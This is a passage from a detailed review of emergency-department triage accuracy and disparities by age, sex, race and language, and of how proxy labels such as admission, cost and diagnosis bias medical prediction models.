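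*Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* (Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues, 2026) covers 78,411 visits for behavioural-health problems, such as depression, self-harm or aggression, at 15 US departments between 2021 and 2023. Nurses assigned level 2 in 83.5% of these visits, because the handbook recommends it for anyone who is a danger to themselves or others and offers little further guidance. When nearly every child is level 2, the scale no longer helps staff decide which child to see first. The Australian mental-health scale instead describes observed and reported symptoms for each of five levels.

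Hoffmann and colleagues took their definitions of mistriage from the version 5 handbook, but many of the visits took place before its release, so the study was not a test of version 5. By those definitions, nurses overtriaged 57% of the classifiable visits and undertriaged 8.5%. The overtriage figure may be too high because the records did not show whether a child was dangerous or suicidal. If a nurse followed the handbook and assigned level 2 to a suicidal 14-year-old with normal vital signs, no pain and no emergency medication, the visit would count as overtriaged.

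Nurses undertriaged similar shares of visits by Hispanic (8.1%), Black (8.3%) and White (8.5%) children, but after adjustment, the odds of undertriage were 46% higher for Hispanic children and 28% higher for Black children than for White children. The adjustment covered age, arrival time, medical history and, probably most important, the hospital. If Hispanic and Black children more often go to hospitals that undertriage less, the raw rates can match even though those children are undertriaged more often than White children at each hospital. This explanation is plausible, but the disparity appears only after adjustment, so the finding depends on the adjustment being right.

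Berkowitz, McCollum and Chamberlain (2025), in *Race, ethnicity, and language association with Undertriage in Pediatric emergency medicine*, found the reverse at a single trauma centre. Compared with Black children, White children had about twice the odds of undertriage and Hispanic children had 1.7 times the odds. A child counted as undertriaged if the nurse gave level 4 or 5 and the child was later admitted or received oxygen, intravenous drugs or nebulised drugs. Black children might have been better triaged there, or clinicians might have been slower to give them those treatments, which would have produced the same numbers.

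In both studies, families who preferred Spanish had higher odds of undertriage, 1.3 times as high in the behavioural-health study and 1.6 times as high at the trauma centre. Hoffmann and colleagues note that emergency clinicians routinely underuse professional interpreters, and a triage nurse depends on the patient's account more than almost anyone else in the hospital. But among Kaiser's adult patients, those whose first language was not English had a slightly lower risk of undertriage.

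### Women and men

In the Kaiser data, women had a 19% lower risk of undertriage than men. Hinson, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, found something similar in 96,071 visits to a hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil. They compared the nurse's ESI level with a second one that the treating physician entered at the end of each visit. Among patients whom nurses had placed at level 3, women had 19% lower odds than men of being placed at level 1 or 2 by the physician. Undertriage did not differ by sex at levels 4 and 5. Nurses also overtriaged women more often than men.

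These results seem to conflict with earlier research in which women with heart attacks received less urgent triage levels than men. Both can be true, because an average over all complaints can hide a serious problem in one of them. The studies may also address different questions. Sax and colleagues asked whether patients later received more treatment than their level implied. Another approach is to ask whether a woman would have received a different level if she were a man.

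Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, tried to answer the second question with records from Bordeaux University Hospital. The same nurse can't triage the same patient twice under identical conditions, so they fine-tuned a language model on the records to stand in for the nurses. It predicted the triage level a nurse had given from free-text notes and structured data. On 72,444 held-out visits, the model agreed with the recorded levels about as well as human triage staff typically agree with each other.

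A second language model then rewrote each test record, changing only the patient's sex. This takes care in French, where adjectives and participles change with gender. Two reviewers, one of them an emergency physician, checked 500 of the rewritten records and found no change to the clinical content serious enough to count as a failure. The researchers ran both versions through the triage model and compared the predicted levels.

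The female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely to get a less urgent level than the male version. On records from the Boston hospital, the difference was 2.2 points. In both places it was largest at level 3 and negligible for the most critical patients, which again suggests that bias affects triage most where the scale leaves the most to judgement. When the researchers retrained the model on Boston records without any mention of sex, the gap between men's and women's predicted levels disappeared.

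This finding is directly about a model and only indirectly about nurses. Swapping the patient's sex changed the predicted level in 8.4% of the Bordeaux pairs and 28% of the Boston pairs, but these changes mostly cancelled out, so the net effects of 1.1 and 2.2 points are small compared with the noise. Changing only the wording of the notes made the predictions more urgent whether the patient was originally male or female, and changing only the sex field made them less urgent in both cases. The model must therefore be responding partly to the editing itself.

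One result does suggest that the skew against female versions came from the staff. The model was also given the sex of the triage nurse, and the skew appeared almost entirely in visits that female nurses had triaged. Random quirks of a language model would be unlikely to vary with the nurse's sex, though male and female nurses may have worked different shifts or seen different patients. Guerra-Adames and colleagues present the audit as a way to generate hypotheses and do not claim to have shown that women come to harm.

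The method may also miss bias that is already in the notes. If a nurse asks a woman fewer questions about her chest pain, or writes "anxious" when they would have written "sweating" for a man, changing the pronouns afterwards does not correct this.

### Older adults

Earlier studies, including the one from Porto Alegre, suggested that triage scales undertriage older people more often, but Sax and colleagues found a 34% lower risk of undertriage in patients aged 80 and over than in those aged 18 to 29. In Porto Alegre, patients aged 70 or over had higher odds of undertriage than patients under 30, by a factor of 1.5 among those the nurse had placed at level 3 and 2.2 among those placed at level 4 or 5. Higher odds make medical sense because older people with serious infections may have no fever, and older patients can become confused instead of having a symptom that points to the diseased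 organ.

Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, offers most of what is needed to reconcile them. The study covers 418,025 visits to the Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. A patient had a critical outcome if they died in the emergency department or the hospital, or reached intensive care within 24 hours. Levels 3 to 5 counted as undertriage for these patients. The same data give opposite answers depending on the denominator:

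| | Aged 18 to 64 | Aged 80 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Of patients with a critical outcome, share at levels 3 to 5 | 14.0% | 11.1% |
| Of all visits, share with a critical outcome at levels 3 to 5 | 0.55% | 1.42% |
| Of patients at levels 3 to 5, share with a critical outcome | 0.8% | 3.2% |

Older patients do better in the first row. A critically ill 85-year-old was more likely than a critically ill 40-year-old to be near the front of the queue, partly because nurses placed more than half of all patients over 80 at level 1 or 2. Older patients do worse in the other rows because critical illness is over three times as common among them, so more of them are missed even at a lower miss rate. Hinson and colleagues' comparison resembles the third row because it starts from patients already at a given level.

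The third row matters most to a physician looking at a waiting room. An 80-year-old at levels 3 to 5 was about four times as likely to have a critical outcome as a younger adult at the same levels. The scale was also worse at separating older patients by risk, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.82 for younger adults.

Age also appears protective in Kaiser's result mostly because nurses overtriage the young so often. Sax and colleagues estimated the risk of undertriage by comparing undertriaged visits only with correctly triaged ones, leaving out overtriaged visits. Nurses overtriaged 41% of the youngest adults but only 17% of the oldest, so the comparison excludes much more of the young group. As a share of all visits, undertriage is nearly the same for both groups, at 3.3% for the youngest and 3.0% for the oldest. Without the overtriaged visits, the shares become 5.6% and 3.6%. The ratio of oldest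 to youngest is then about 0.65, close to the published 0.66.

The share of all visits that are undertriaged still doesn't rise with age at Kaiser as it does in Boston, probably in large part because the definitions of undertriage differ. Kaiser's standard also counts a level 5 patient who needed an X-ray as undertriaged, and young adults have far more of the low-acuity visits where this can happen.

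### When the standard depends on the care

The 61-year-old woman with nausea and an aching upper abdomen can show the flaw in this kind of standard. Suppose she is having a heart attack and the nurse gives her level 3, but the physician decides it is indigestion, orders nothing and sends her home with antacids. She has used no resources and received no critical intervention, so under Sax and colleagues' rules the nurse overtriaged her and the correct level was 5.

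If the physician had ordered an electrocardiogram and blood tests and sent the same woman for an urgent procedure to open the artery, she would count as undertriaged at the same triage level. The reference standard measures need by the care a patient receives, so a patient whom clinicians wrongly deny care appears not to have needed it.

If this happened equally to everyone, it would lower measured undertriage in every group and leave comparisons between groups roughly intact. The comparisons become misleading when it happens more to some groups than others. Suppose two groups of 100 patients have identical illnesses, and 20 patients in each need critical treatment. In group X, nurses place 16 of the 20 at level 2 and 4 at level 3, and physicians later recognise and treat all of them. In group Y, nurses place only 10 at level 2 and 10 at level 3. Physicians recognise 4 of the 10 at level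 3 and send the other 6 home after one test or none.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who needed critical treatment | 20 | 20 |
| Of these, at level 3 (true undertriage) | 4 | 10 |
| Treated later, so counted as undertriaged | 4 | 4 |
| Sent home, so counted as overtriaged | 0 | 6 |
| True sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 71% |

Measured undertriage is 4% in both groups, although nurses actually undertriaged group Y two and a half times as often as group X. Group Y also appears to have 6 extra overtriaged patients, so a manager who saw the figures might conclude that nurses were too generous to that group. If physicians had sent 8 group Y patients home instead of 6, the group's measured undertriage would have been 2%, and its patients would have looked better triaged than group X's.

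The two mistakes are also likely to occur together. Hinson and colleagues cite evidence that the triage level itself influences how many tests physicians order and whom they admit. Clinicians expect fast-track patients to have minor problems, so a low triage level can lead to less care, which later makes the level seem justified.

Delays in treatment can also hide undertriage. Under the Kaiser rules, an intervention counts as top-tier only if it happens within an hour of arrival. If a patient assigned to level 2 needed a breathing tube immediately but waited 70 minutes for it, the intervention falls into the second tier and the rules classify level 2 as correct.

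Excessive treatment can bias the measure in the opposite direction by creating apparent undertriage. Kaiser's list of critical interventions includes injected psychiatric drugs. Hoffmann and colleagues, whose list includes drugs used to restrain patients, warn that clinicians may see Black youths as older or more aggressive than they are. If staff sedate one group more readily, that group will seem to have been undertriaged. Language barriers could have a similar effect, because a clinician who can't get a clear history may order extra tests, which would make a level 4 rating count as undertriage.

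The group differences in overtriage are the results most vulnerable to this problem. Kaiser's Black patients had a 5% higher risk of overtriage than White patients, which could mean that nurses rated their urgency too high or that physicians then did too little for them. The lower undertriage of women and Berkowitz and colleagues' contrary findings on race are vulnerable in the same way. The 18% higher undertriage of Black adults could be off in either direction, because withheld care would make the true gap larger and unnecessary sedation would make it smaller. Hinson and colleagues used a physician's judgement as their standard instead of a program's, but the physician knew which resources the patient had used.

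Death and intensive care admission depend less than testing does on whether clinicians recognize a patient's needs. Admission is still a decision, however, and for a frail 85-year-old it depends on what the patient wants as well as how ill they are. Nguyen found that the scale also ranked older patients less accurately than younger ones when death was the only outcome, so admission decisions are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

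The video experiment is the least exposed to this problem, because its correct levels come from the handbook and no actor received any care. The Bordeaux audit needs no reference standard, but without one it can't show whether the male or the female version of a record got the right level. Comparing nurses with coded ESI rules avoids the problem to the extent that the rules use only what was known at triage. The comparison can then show who gets a less urgent level than the scale prescribes, or than similar patients get, but it will miss anyone whose urgency the scale underrates.

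## What does a model learn when it is trained to predict admission?

Triage models are often trained to predict hospital admission because every hospital records it, usually within hours of the patient's arrival, and because it is common. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.8 million emergency visits to the Mount Sinai health system in New York, of which 17.5% ended in admission, giving a model over 300,000 positive cases. By comparison, only about 2% of the visits that Raita and colleagues studied ended in intensive care or death. In *Predicting hospital admission at emergency department triage using machine learning*, Hong, Haimovich and Taylor (2018) trained nine models on visits to three emergency departments, with up to 972 variables per visit and only admission or discharge as the label.

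Hospitals don't all define admission the same way, so two identical patients can get opposite labels. When the emergency department kept patients for observation, a Mayo Clinic study counted them as admitted, but Mount Sinai did not.

The larger difficulty is that admission is a physician's decision, and illness is only one of the reasons for it. A score of 40% means that physicians admitted 40% of past patients with similar records. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the general problem, in which decision-makers care about something nobody records, such as medical need, while the model predicts a recorded proxy for it. The physician also has information the model doesn't, such as test results that arrive after triage.

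### Physicians and hospitals

A patient's chance of admission depends heavily on which physician sees them. *Variation in Emergency Department Physician Admitting Practices and Subsequent Mortality* (Coussens and Ly, 2024) compared 2,098 physicians in 105 emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, adjusting for the patient's age, sex and ESI level, the time of arrival and the room. Within the same department, a physician at the 90th percentile admitted 56.6% of patients with chest pain, and one at the 10th percentile admitted 32.6%. The patients of high- and low-admitting physicians had been about equally healthy beforehand. Which physician saw the patient accounted for 9.3% of the variation in chest-pain admissions, compared with 4.4% for the ESI level. For abdominal pain, the physician accounted for slightly less than the ESI level did.

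Coussens and Ly found that the extra admissions had no detectable effect on survival after either a week or a year. Patients admitted by high-admitting physicians were also more likely to go home within 24 hours. Admission may have helped the extra patients in other ways, but many of these positive labels probably belong to people who could safely have gone home without being admitted.

*Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?* (Brown, Marostica and Martini, 2026) seems to contradict this. Admission rates among the busier clinicians at the Mayo Clinic in Phoenix ranged from 24.3% to 39.9%, yet telling a model which clinician had the case did not improve its predictions. Brown and colleagues conclude that the clinicians' rates differ because their patients do. Their test is too weak to show that, because the standard deviation between clinicians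 was 3.5 percentage points, which could account for less than 1% of the variance in who was admitted. Knowing the clinician would hardly help a model even if the clinicians' habits caused the whole difference.

Individual physicians' habits may also distort a triage model less than the Veterans Affairs figures suggest. If patients are assigned to physicians more or less at random, the model is trained on similar patients whom some physicians admitted and others sent home, and it learns the department's average admission rate for such patients. The habits then act as noise, which more data will reduce. More data won't correct a habit that a whole hospital shares, or that nearly all physicians apply to the same kind of patient.

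Hospitals differ even more than physicians do in how often they admit patients. In *Early death after discharge from emergency departments*, Obermeyer, Cohn and colleagues (2017) studied patients on Medicare, the US public insurance that mainly covers people over 65. The fifth of hospitals with the lowest admission rates admitted about 15% of these patients, and the highest fifth admitted 56%. Some of the reasons have nothing to do with illness. For example, to admit someone in a small hospital with no dedicated inpatient physicians, the emergency physician has to find a primary care doctor willing to take on the patient and visit the ward.

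The researchers mainly studied patients who died within seven days of being sent home. To focus on unexpected deaths, they left out people aged 90 or over, nursing-home residents and anyone with a diagnosed life-limiting illness. They still found 12,375 deaths after 10.1 million discharges, equivalent to about 10,000 a year nationally. The death rate after discharge was 0.27% in the hospitals that admitted least and 0.08% in those that admitted most, even though the low-admitting hospitals had healthier patients overall.

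These figures do not show that admission would have saved anyone, and Obermeyer and colleagues warn against treating them as evidence of error. Part of the difference arises because a hospital that admits more people will have more of its deaths on the wards and fewer among those it sends home, even if admission helps nobody. But admission is a misleading label even if it would not have saved these patients. Someone who dies of a heart attack two days after going home was probably in danger at triage, yet a model trained to predict admission is trained with that visit labelled as safe.

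A diagnosis of confusion or another altered mental state was 4.4 times as common among these early deaths as among other visits, and malaise or fatigue was 3 times as common. Chest pain was slightly less common, perhaps because hospitals have standard tests and protocols for it. A model trained on admission would reproduce any tendency to underestimate vague complaints, such as the 61-year-old's nausea.

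### Beds, insurance and help at home

Physicians may admit fewer people when the wards are full. Blom, Jonsson and colleagues (2014), in *The probability of patients being admitted from the emergency department*, examined 118,668 visits to a hospital in Helsingborg, Sweden. When bed occupancy was above 105%, the odds of admission were 0.74 times the odds when it was below 95%, after adjustment for triage priority, age and complaint. At that ratio, a patient with a 50% chance of admission at the lower occupancy would have about a 43% chance at the higher. Blom and colleagues could not tell whether physicians had sent home some people who needed a bed or had been admitting people unnecessarily when beds were free.

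Tolestam Heyman, Engström and colleagues (2020), in *Likelihood of admission to hospital from the emergency department*, did not find the effect in 89,503 visits to two other Swedish hospitals. Beds in those hospitals were 87% full on average, compared with about 95% in Helsingborg, so shortages may have been too rare to affect decisions. The odds of admission were 13% lower at weekends, after adjustment for triage level. A model given the day of arrival will learn to score weekend patients lower, whether because they are less ill or because the hospital works differently at weekends.

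The evidence on insurance is harder to interpret. Venkatesh and colleagues studied patients with asthma, pneumonia or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to NEJM Journal Watch, they limited the analysis to 160 hospitals so that differences in what hospitals could treat would not distort the result. AJMC's *does insurance status affect hospital care for pulmonary patients* reports that uninsured patients were more likely than privately insured ones to be sent home or transferred. An accompanying editorial noted that people without a regular doctor may come to the emergency department with milder illness. Low income doesn't always go with fewer admissions. Among Medicare patients, those who also had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, had a slightly higher adjusted admission rate than the rest (36.3% against 34.7%).

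Help at home is probably the least studied influence on admission. *The impact of payer status on hospital admissions* reports that admitted patients at one academic medical centre were more often divorced or separated. That would fit with physicians being reluctant to discharge people who live alone, but this is a raw comparison, and other differences between the patients could explain it. Physicians also have reason to think about what happens after discharge. In *Ambulatory Follow-up and Outcomes Among Medicare Beneficiaries After Emergency Department Discharge*, patients who saw a clinician after going home had a 51% lower risk of dying within 30 days than those who did not. People who are well enough to reach a clinic are less likely to die anyway, so the appointment itself explains only part of the difference.

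Admitting someone because they live alone or can't get to a follow-up appointment may be the right decision, but it makes admission a poor label for triage. Suppose two people have the same mild pneumonia, and the physician admits the one who lives alone and sends the other home to a spouse. Neither needed to see the physician sooner than the other, but the model learns to put people like the admitted patient ahead.

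### The patient's group

Admission rates also differ by race and sex among patients with similar clinical records. In *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay*, Coggan, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) matched patients from 389,835 visits to a Boston teaching hospital on complaint, vital signs, other illnesses and triage level. The odds of admission were 26% lower for Black patients and 32% lower for Hispanic patients than for White patients, and 16% higher for men than for women. Nurses had already given Black and Hispanic patients less urgent triage levels, so matching on triage level leaves out part of the total gap.

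Coggan and colleagues could not check whether insurance explained the difference, because the dataset includes insurance and marital status only for admitted patients. These missing values can also mislead developers, because a model given those two fields would learn that a blank means the patient went home.

*Analysis of Consistency in Emergency Department Physician Variation in Propensity for Admission* (Khidir, McWilliams and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern in a national sample of 4.6 million Medicare visits. The adjusted admission rate was 36.0% for White patients and 30.2% for Black patients, and 36.8% for men and 33.7% for women. Physicians with high admission rates for White patients also had high rates for Black patients, with a correlation of 0.98. Khidir and colleagues argue that personal bias would vary more between physicians, so the causes are more likely structural,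 such as poor access to primary care, which brings people to the emergency department with less serious problems. But a bias shared by most physicians would produce the same pattern. Whatever the cause, a gap shared by nearly all physicians does not average out when a model is trained on their decisions.

The gap may partly reflect milder illness. If physicians often sent seriously ill Black patients home, more Black patients would be expected to die soon after discharge. But among the discharged patients that Obermeyer and colleagues followed, non-White patients had 16% lower odds of dying within a week than White patients, after adjustment for age and other illnesses. However, a group's average risk can be low because many of its members came with minor problems, even if physicians require its seriously ill members to be sicker before admitting them. There is also a gap in emergency surgery,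 where home circumstances should matter less. In *Assessing the Relationship Between Race, Language, and Surgical Admissions*, 4.3% of White patients and 1.9% of Black patients went from the emergency department to surgery, and women and uninsured patients also had lower odds of surgery.

### Perfect calibration to the wrong thing

An invented example shows how such a gap affects a queue. Two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 who are seriously ill. Physicians admit 80 of the seriously ill patients in group one but only 60 in group two. They also admit 45 of the other 900 patients in each group. Suppose the triage record has enough information to distinguish the seriously ill patients from the others.

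| | Group one | Group two |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill | 100 | 100 |
| Ill patients admitted | 80 | 60 |
| Other patients admitted | 45 | 45 |
| Overall admission rate | 12.5% | 10.5% |
| Score of an ill patient if the model can infer the group | 80% | 60% |
| Score of an ill patient if it cannot | 70% | 70% |

If the hospital uses the model that can infer the group and gives priority to everyone who scores at least 70%, it will prioritize every ill patient in group one and no ill patient in group two. The model is still perfectly calibrated to admission, both overall and within each group, because physicians admitted 60% of the ill patients in group two. Checking its predictions against admissions would therefore not reveal the problem.

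The model that cannot infer the group gives all 200 ill patients the same score and finds them all. It looks worse on a standard check, however, because it predicts that 70% of the ill patients in group two will be admitted when 60% are. An auditor would therefore report that it overstates their risk. If the developer then recalibrated the model separately for each group, the original error would return.

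Training also favours the first model, because a model that can infer the group from the record can use it to lower the average log loss for the ill patients from 0.611 to 0.587. Deleting the race field may not prevent this, because language, postcode, insurance and the hospital itself can all carry much of the same information.

In this example, lowering the cut-off to 60% would include the seriously ill patients in group two without adding anyone who can wait, because everyone who isn't seriously ill scores only 5%. In real data the scores overlap, so a lower cut-off would also bring in many people who can wait. Lowering the cut-off also wouldn't help in a queue ordered strictly by score, because every ill patient in group one would still go ahead of every ill patient in group two.

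### Forecasting beds

Learning these patterns is not a fault if the hospital only wants to know how many beds to prepare, because the target is then the admission decision itself, including the habits and social reasons behind it. If physicians will admit 105 people from group two, the wards need 105 beds for them, even if a fairer system would have admitted 125. The model that infers the group predicts the right number for each group, while the one that doesn't predicts 115 for each, which would mislead bed managers if the two groups went to different hospitals.

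The Mount Sinai study is an example of this use. Over two months in 2024, Nover and colleagues asked triage nurses to predict whether each patient would need admission, and compared their answers with a model's on 46,912 visits. The published version covers seven hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. The model was right 85.4% of the time and the nurses 81.6%. The model correctly predicted 70.8% of the admissions and the nurses 64.8%. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve its accuracy.

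The purpose of the forecasts was to start arranging beds hours earlier, so that patients wait less in the emergency department for a ward bed. Shorter waits could matter a good deal. Nover and colleagues cite research in which 17.4% of intensive care patients died when their transfer from the emergency department was late, compared with 12.9% when it was not. Their own study did not test whether the forecasts shorten waits.

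A Spanish study of more than 154,000 visits over five years had a similar aim. Redacción Médica's *La IA reduce en casi dos horas la toma de decisión* reports that AI brought the admission decision forward by almost two hours.

But a forecast becomes a priority score if staff use it to reserve beds for particular patients. About four in ten patients flagged by the Mount Sinai model went home, and Nover and colleagues note that holding beds for them would keep patients who have already been admitted waiting. It would also recreate the problem in the example, because a hospital that reserved beds for everyone scoring at least 70% would have one ready for each ill patient in group one and none for those in group two, including the 60 whom physicians were about to admit. Bed managers can avoid this by using only the total. If the probabilities for everyone in the waiting room add up to 12, the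 hospital should expect to need about 12 beds, and nobody has to decide in advance who gets them.

### When admission is good enough for triage

Admission tracks severity. At Mount Sinai, physicians admitted 64.8% of patients at ESI level 1, 38.6% at level 2, 16.0% at level 3 and under 2% at levels 4 and 5. In the study by Tolestam Heyman and colleagues, the most urgent triage level predicted admission better than anything else they measured. Some of this is circular, since physicians know the triage level when they decide whether to admit. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that inpatients were more likely to die in hospitals that admitted more people. If those hospitals had been admitting healthy patients, their inpatient death rate should have been lower. Admission also captures illnesses such as appendicitis, which need treatment but rarely end in intensive care or death.

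Admission is therefore a reasonable label when physicians admit equally ill patients at about the same rate regardless of group, and when the other influences on their decisions are unrelated to anything in the triage record. Data from a single hospital with spare beds and good follow-up care for everyone might nearly meet both conditions, but data pooled from many hospitals probably won't if the model can infer which hospital a patient went to. Checking the first condition requires a measure of illness that doesn't depend on the admission decision, such as deaths within a week among all patients, including those sent home.

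Even where both conditions hold, admission is a poor indicator of how soon someone needs to be seen. Nearly half of the patients the Mayo Clinic admitted had been triaged at level 3, and many of them could presumably have waited an hour without harm. A level 1 patient who goes home after treatment for low blood sugar, however, is labeled 0, for not admitted. It is safer to use admission to sort the less urgent patients after something else has identified the emergencies, which is roughly what the tool described by Levin and colleagues does.

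Whether critical cases are too rare to train on depends on how many records a developer has. In the survey that Raita and colleagues used, critical cases made up 2% of visits, or about 2,700, which is not many for a model that has to learn from rare combinations of symptoms. The same share of Mount Sinai's 1.8 million visits would be about 36,000, so a health system of that size has much less reason to train on admission instead.

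## What happens when cost, diagnosis or treatment stands in for illness?

Besides admission, developers use the cost of care, recorded diagnoses, positive test results and ordered treatments to stand in for illness. All of these rise with illness, but they also depend on whether the patient reached a clinician and what the clinician then did, so two equally ill people can have very different records.

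### The care-management study

Care-management programmes give people with complex illnesses a dedicated nurse, extra primary care appointments and help with coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so they should go to the people the programme would help most. It is hard to predict how much each person would benefit, so health systems assume that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most, and developers build software to predict need.

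One such product, Optum's Impact Pro, affected an estimated 100 million Americans, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) drew on its scores, inputs and label for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The software used the previous year's insurance claims, without race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year.

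The score predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more active chronic conditions than White patients (4.8 compared with 3.8). Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse blood sugar control, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia than White patients with the same score.

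The cause was lower spending on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Across the sample, Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than White patients but cost only 12% more. Their care cost an average of $8,442 a year, $1,801 less than care for White patients with the same number of conditions. If spending rises in proportion to illness, a Black patient with the same predicted cost as a White patient will be about 21% sicker (10,243 / 8,442 = 1.21), close to the gap at the threshold. Black patients also had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients.

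Cost was still a natural label to choose. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that it is available in many datasets and needs no cleaning. One purpose of these programmes is also to save money. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used products, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), an early summary of the work, notes that the spending figures were accurate and that the mistake was to treat them as a measure of health.

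### How much would another label change?

The study's best-known result is that removing the gap would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced White patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They stopped when the patients at the margin were equally ill.

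A hospital that changed its label should not expect to reach 46.5%. The swaps use the illnesses patients turned out to have, information no software would have in advance. They also bring in only Black patients from below the line, however sick the White patients there are.

A more realistic guide comes from three models that the researchers trained themselves, with the same data and method but different labels. They tested the models on patients held out from training:

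| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected under the new label had about 40% more illness in total but accounted for about a quarter less spending, so it would be less useful to an insurer that mainly wants to find expensive patients. Avoidable cost is a compromise between the two labels, and is arguably closer to the purpose of a programme that tries to keep people out of hospital.

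According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Optum called the study's conclusion "misleading" because health systems consider many things besides the cost model, most importantly the doctor's expertise. In the study, doctors did have a say in who enrolled, and 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made it 26.9%. Doctors' judgement therefore corrected only a small part of the problem, although enrolment also depended on administrative rules and on things that the records don't show.

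### After 2019

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company, without pay, on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The new label cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions, with no change to the inputs or the training method.

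New York's regulators told Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. The researchers and the company planned to include the improvements in a later version of the product, but public evidence that they did is hard to find. The 84% figure therefore shows what a new label could do, but may not describe what hospitals now use.

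Later research has found that the cost label also fails the sickest patients of both races. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-examined the care-management score using synthetic records that the original team had generated from its data. They converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and grouped the records by medical similarity. The predictions were accurate on average, at 1.35 conditions against 1.36 observed. But in a third of the records, typically those of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, the score predicted 0.78 too few. It predicted too many for healthier patients, which offset the error in the overall average.

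About half of Black patients' records were in the underpredicted group, compared with a third of White patients' records. Within that group, the score also fell short by 0.61 more conditions for Black patients than for White patients. Finding the sickest patients more accurately would help reduce the first disparity but might leave the second.

Modenesi and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in whether they predicted cost or the number of conditions. The cost model made the same kinds of error as the commercial score. The conditions model had no detectable error in any group of similar patients, though a small overall gap of 0.13 conditions remained between Black and White patients. The cost model, unlike the conditions model, also overstated women's illness relative to men's by 0.73 conditions, perhaps because women use more care at the same level of illness. Since the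 records are synthetic, the exact figures may not hold for the original patients.

### Diagnoses that nobody made

A count of chronic conditions is a better label than cost, but it comes largely from diagnosis codes, which exist only for conditions a doctor has found. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the count understates their need too, and the 26.7% in the table is too low. The blood pressure and laboratory results help to check this, but only for patients who have them.

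A US national survey records whether a doctor has ever diagnosed each participant with diabetes and also gives everyone a blood test, so researchers can measure how far diagnosis understates illness. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) used data on about 18,000 of these adults to train a model to predict a doctor's diagnosis from age, body mass index and race or ethnicity. The model underestimated the true risk of diabetes in every group, and most for Black, Asian and Hispanic adults, because the training data counted people with undiagnosed diabetes as healthy.

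With information on race and ethnicity, the model matched each group's rate of diagnosis but, as with admission, not its rate of illness. The error tends to perpetuate itself because such a model is used to decide whom to screen. People in groups with a lot of undiagnosed diabetes get scores that are too low, so doctors screen fewer of them. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues avoided the problem by counting anyone with a diagnosis or a positive blood test as having diabetes.

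Most developers don't have a blood test for everyone. They can still try to separate illness from detection, using the relationship

recorded rate = true rate × share of cases that doctors find

Suppose 10% of insured people and 10% of uninsured people have diabetes, but doctors diagnose 80% of the cases among the insured and only 50% among the uninsured. The records will show rates of 8% and 5%. A model trained on these diagnoses will rank the uninsured as lower risk, and the diagnoses alone can't show whether they have less diabetes or are diagnosed less often. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) describes a model that includes the effect of insurance on diagnosis as a separate step. Its predictions agreed well with the true diabetes rates, while ordinary regressions on the diagnoses underestimated them. The correction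 depends on an accurate estimate of how much insurance affects diagnosis, which a developer has to learn from other sources or assume.

Missed diagnoses can be more immediately dangerous in an emergency department. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, found that physicians in Florida were about twice as likely to miss a stroke in a Black patient as in a non-Black patient. Strokes are useful for studying missed diagnoses because later records can reveal a stroke that the first physician missed. Philip and Ozkaya compared physicians' testing decisions with a model's estimates of stroke risk and attributed most of the disparity to less testing of Black patients.

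If a triage model's label counted strokes found in the weeks after a visit as well as those diagnosed at the visit, it would include some of the missed cases, but not those of patients who never came back.

### When no test counts as a negative test

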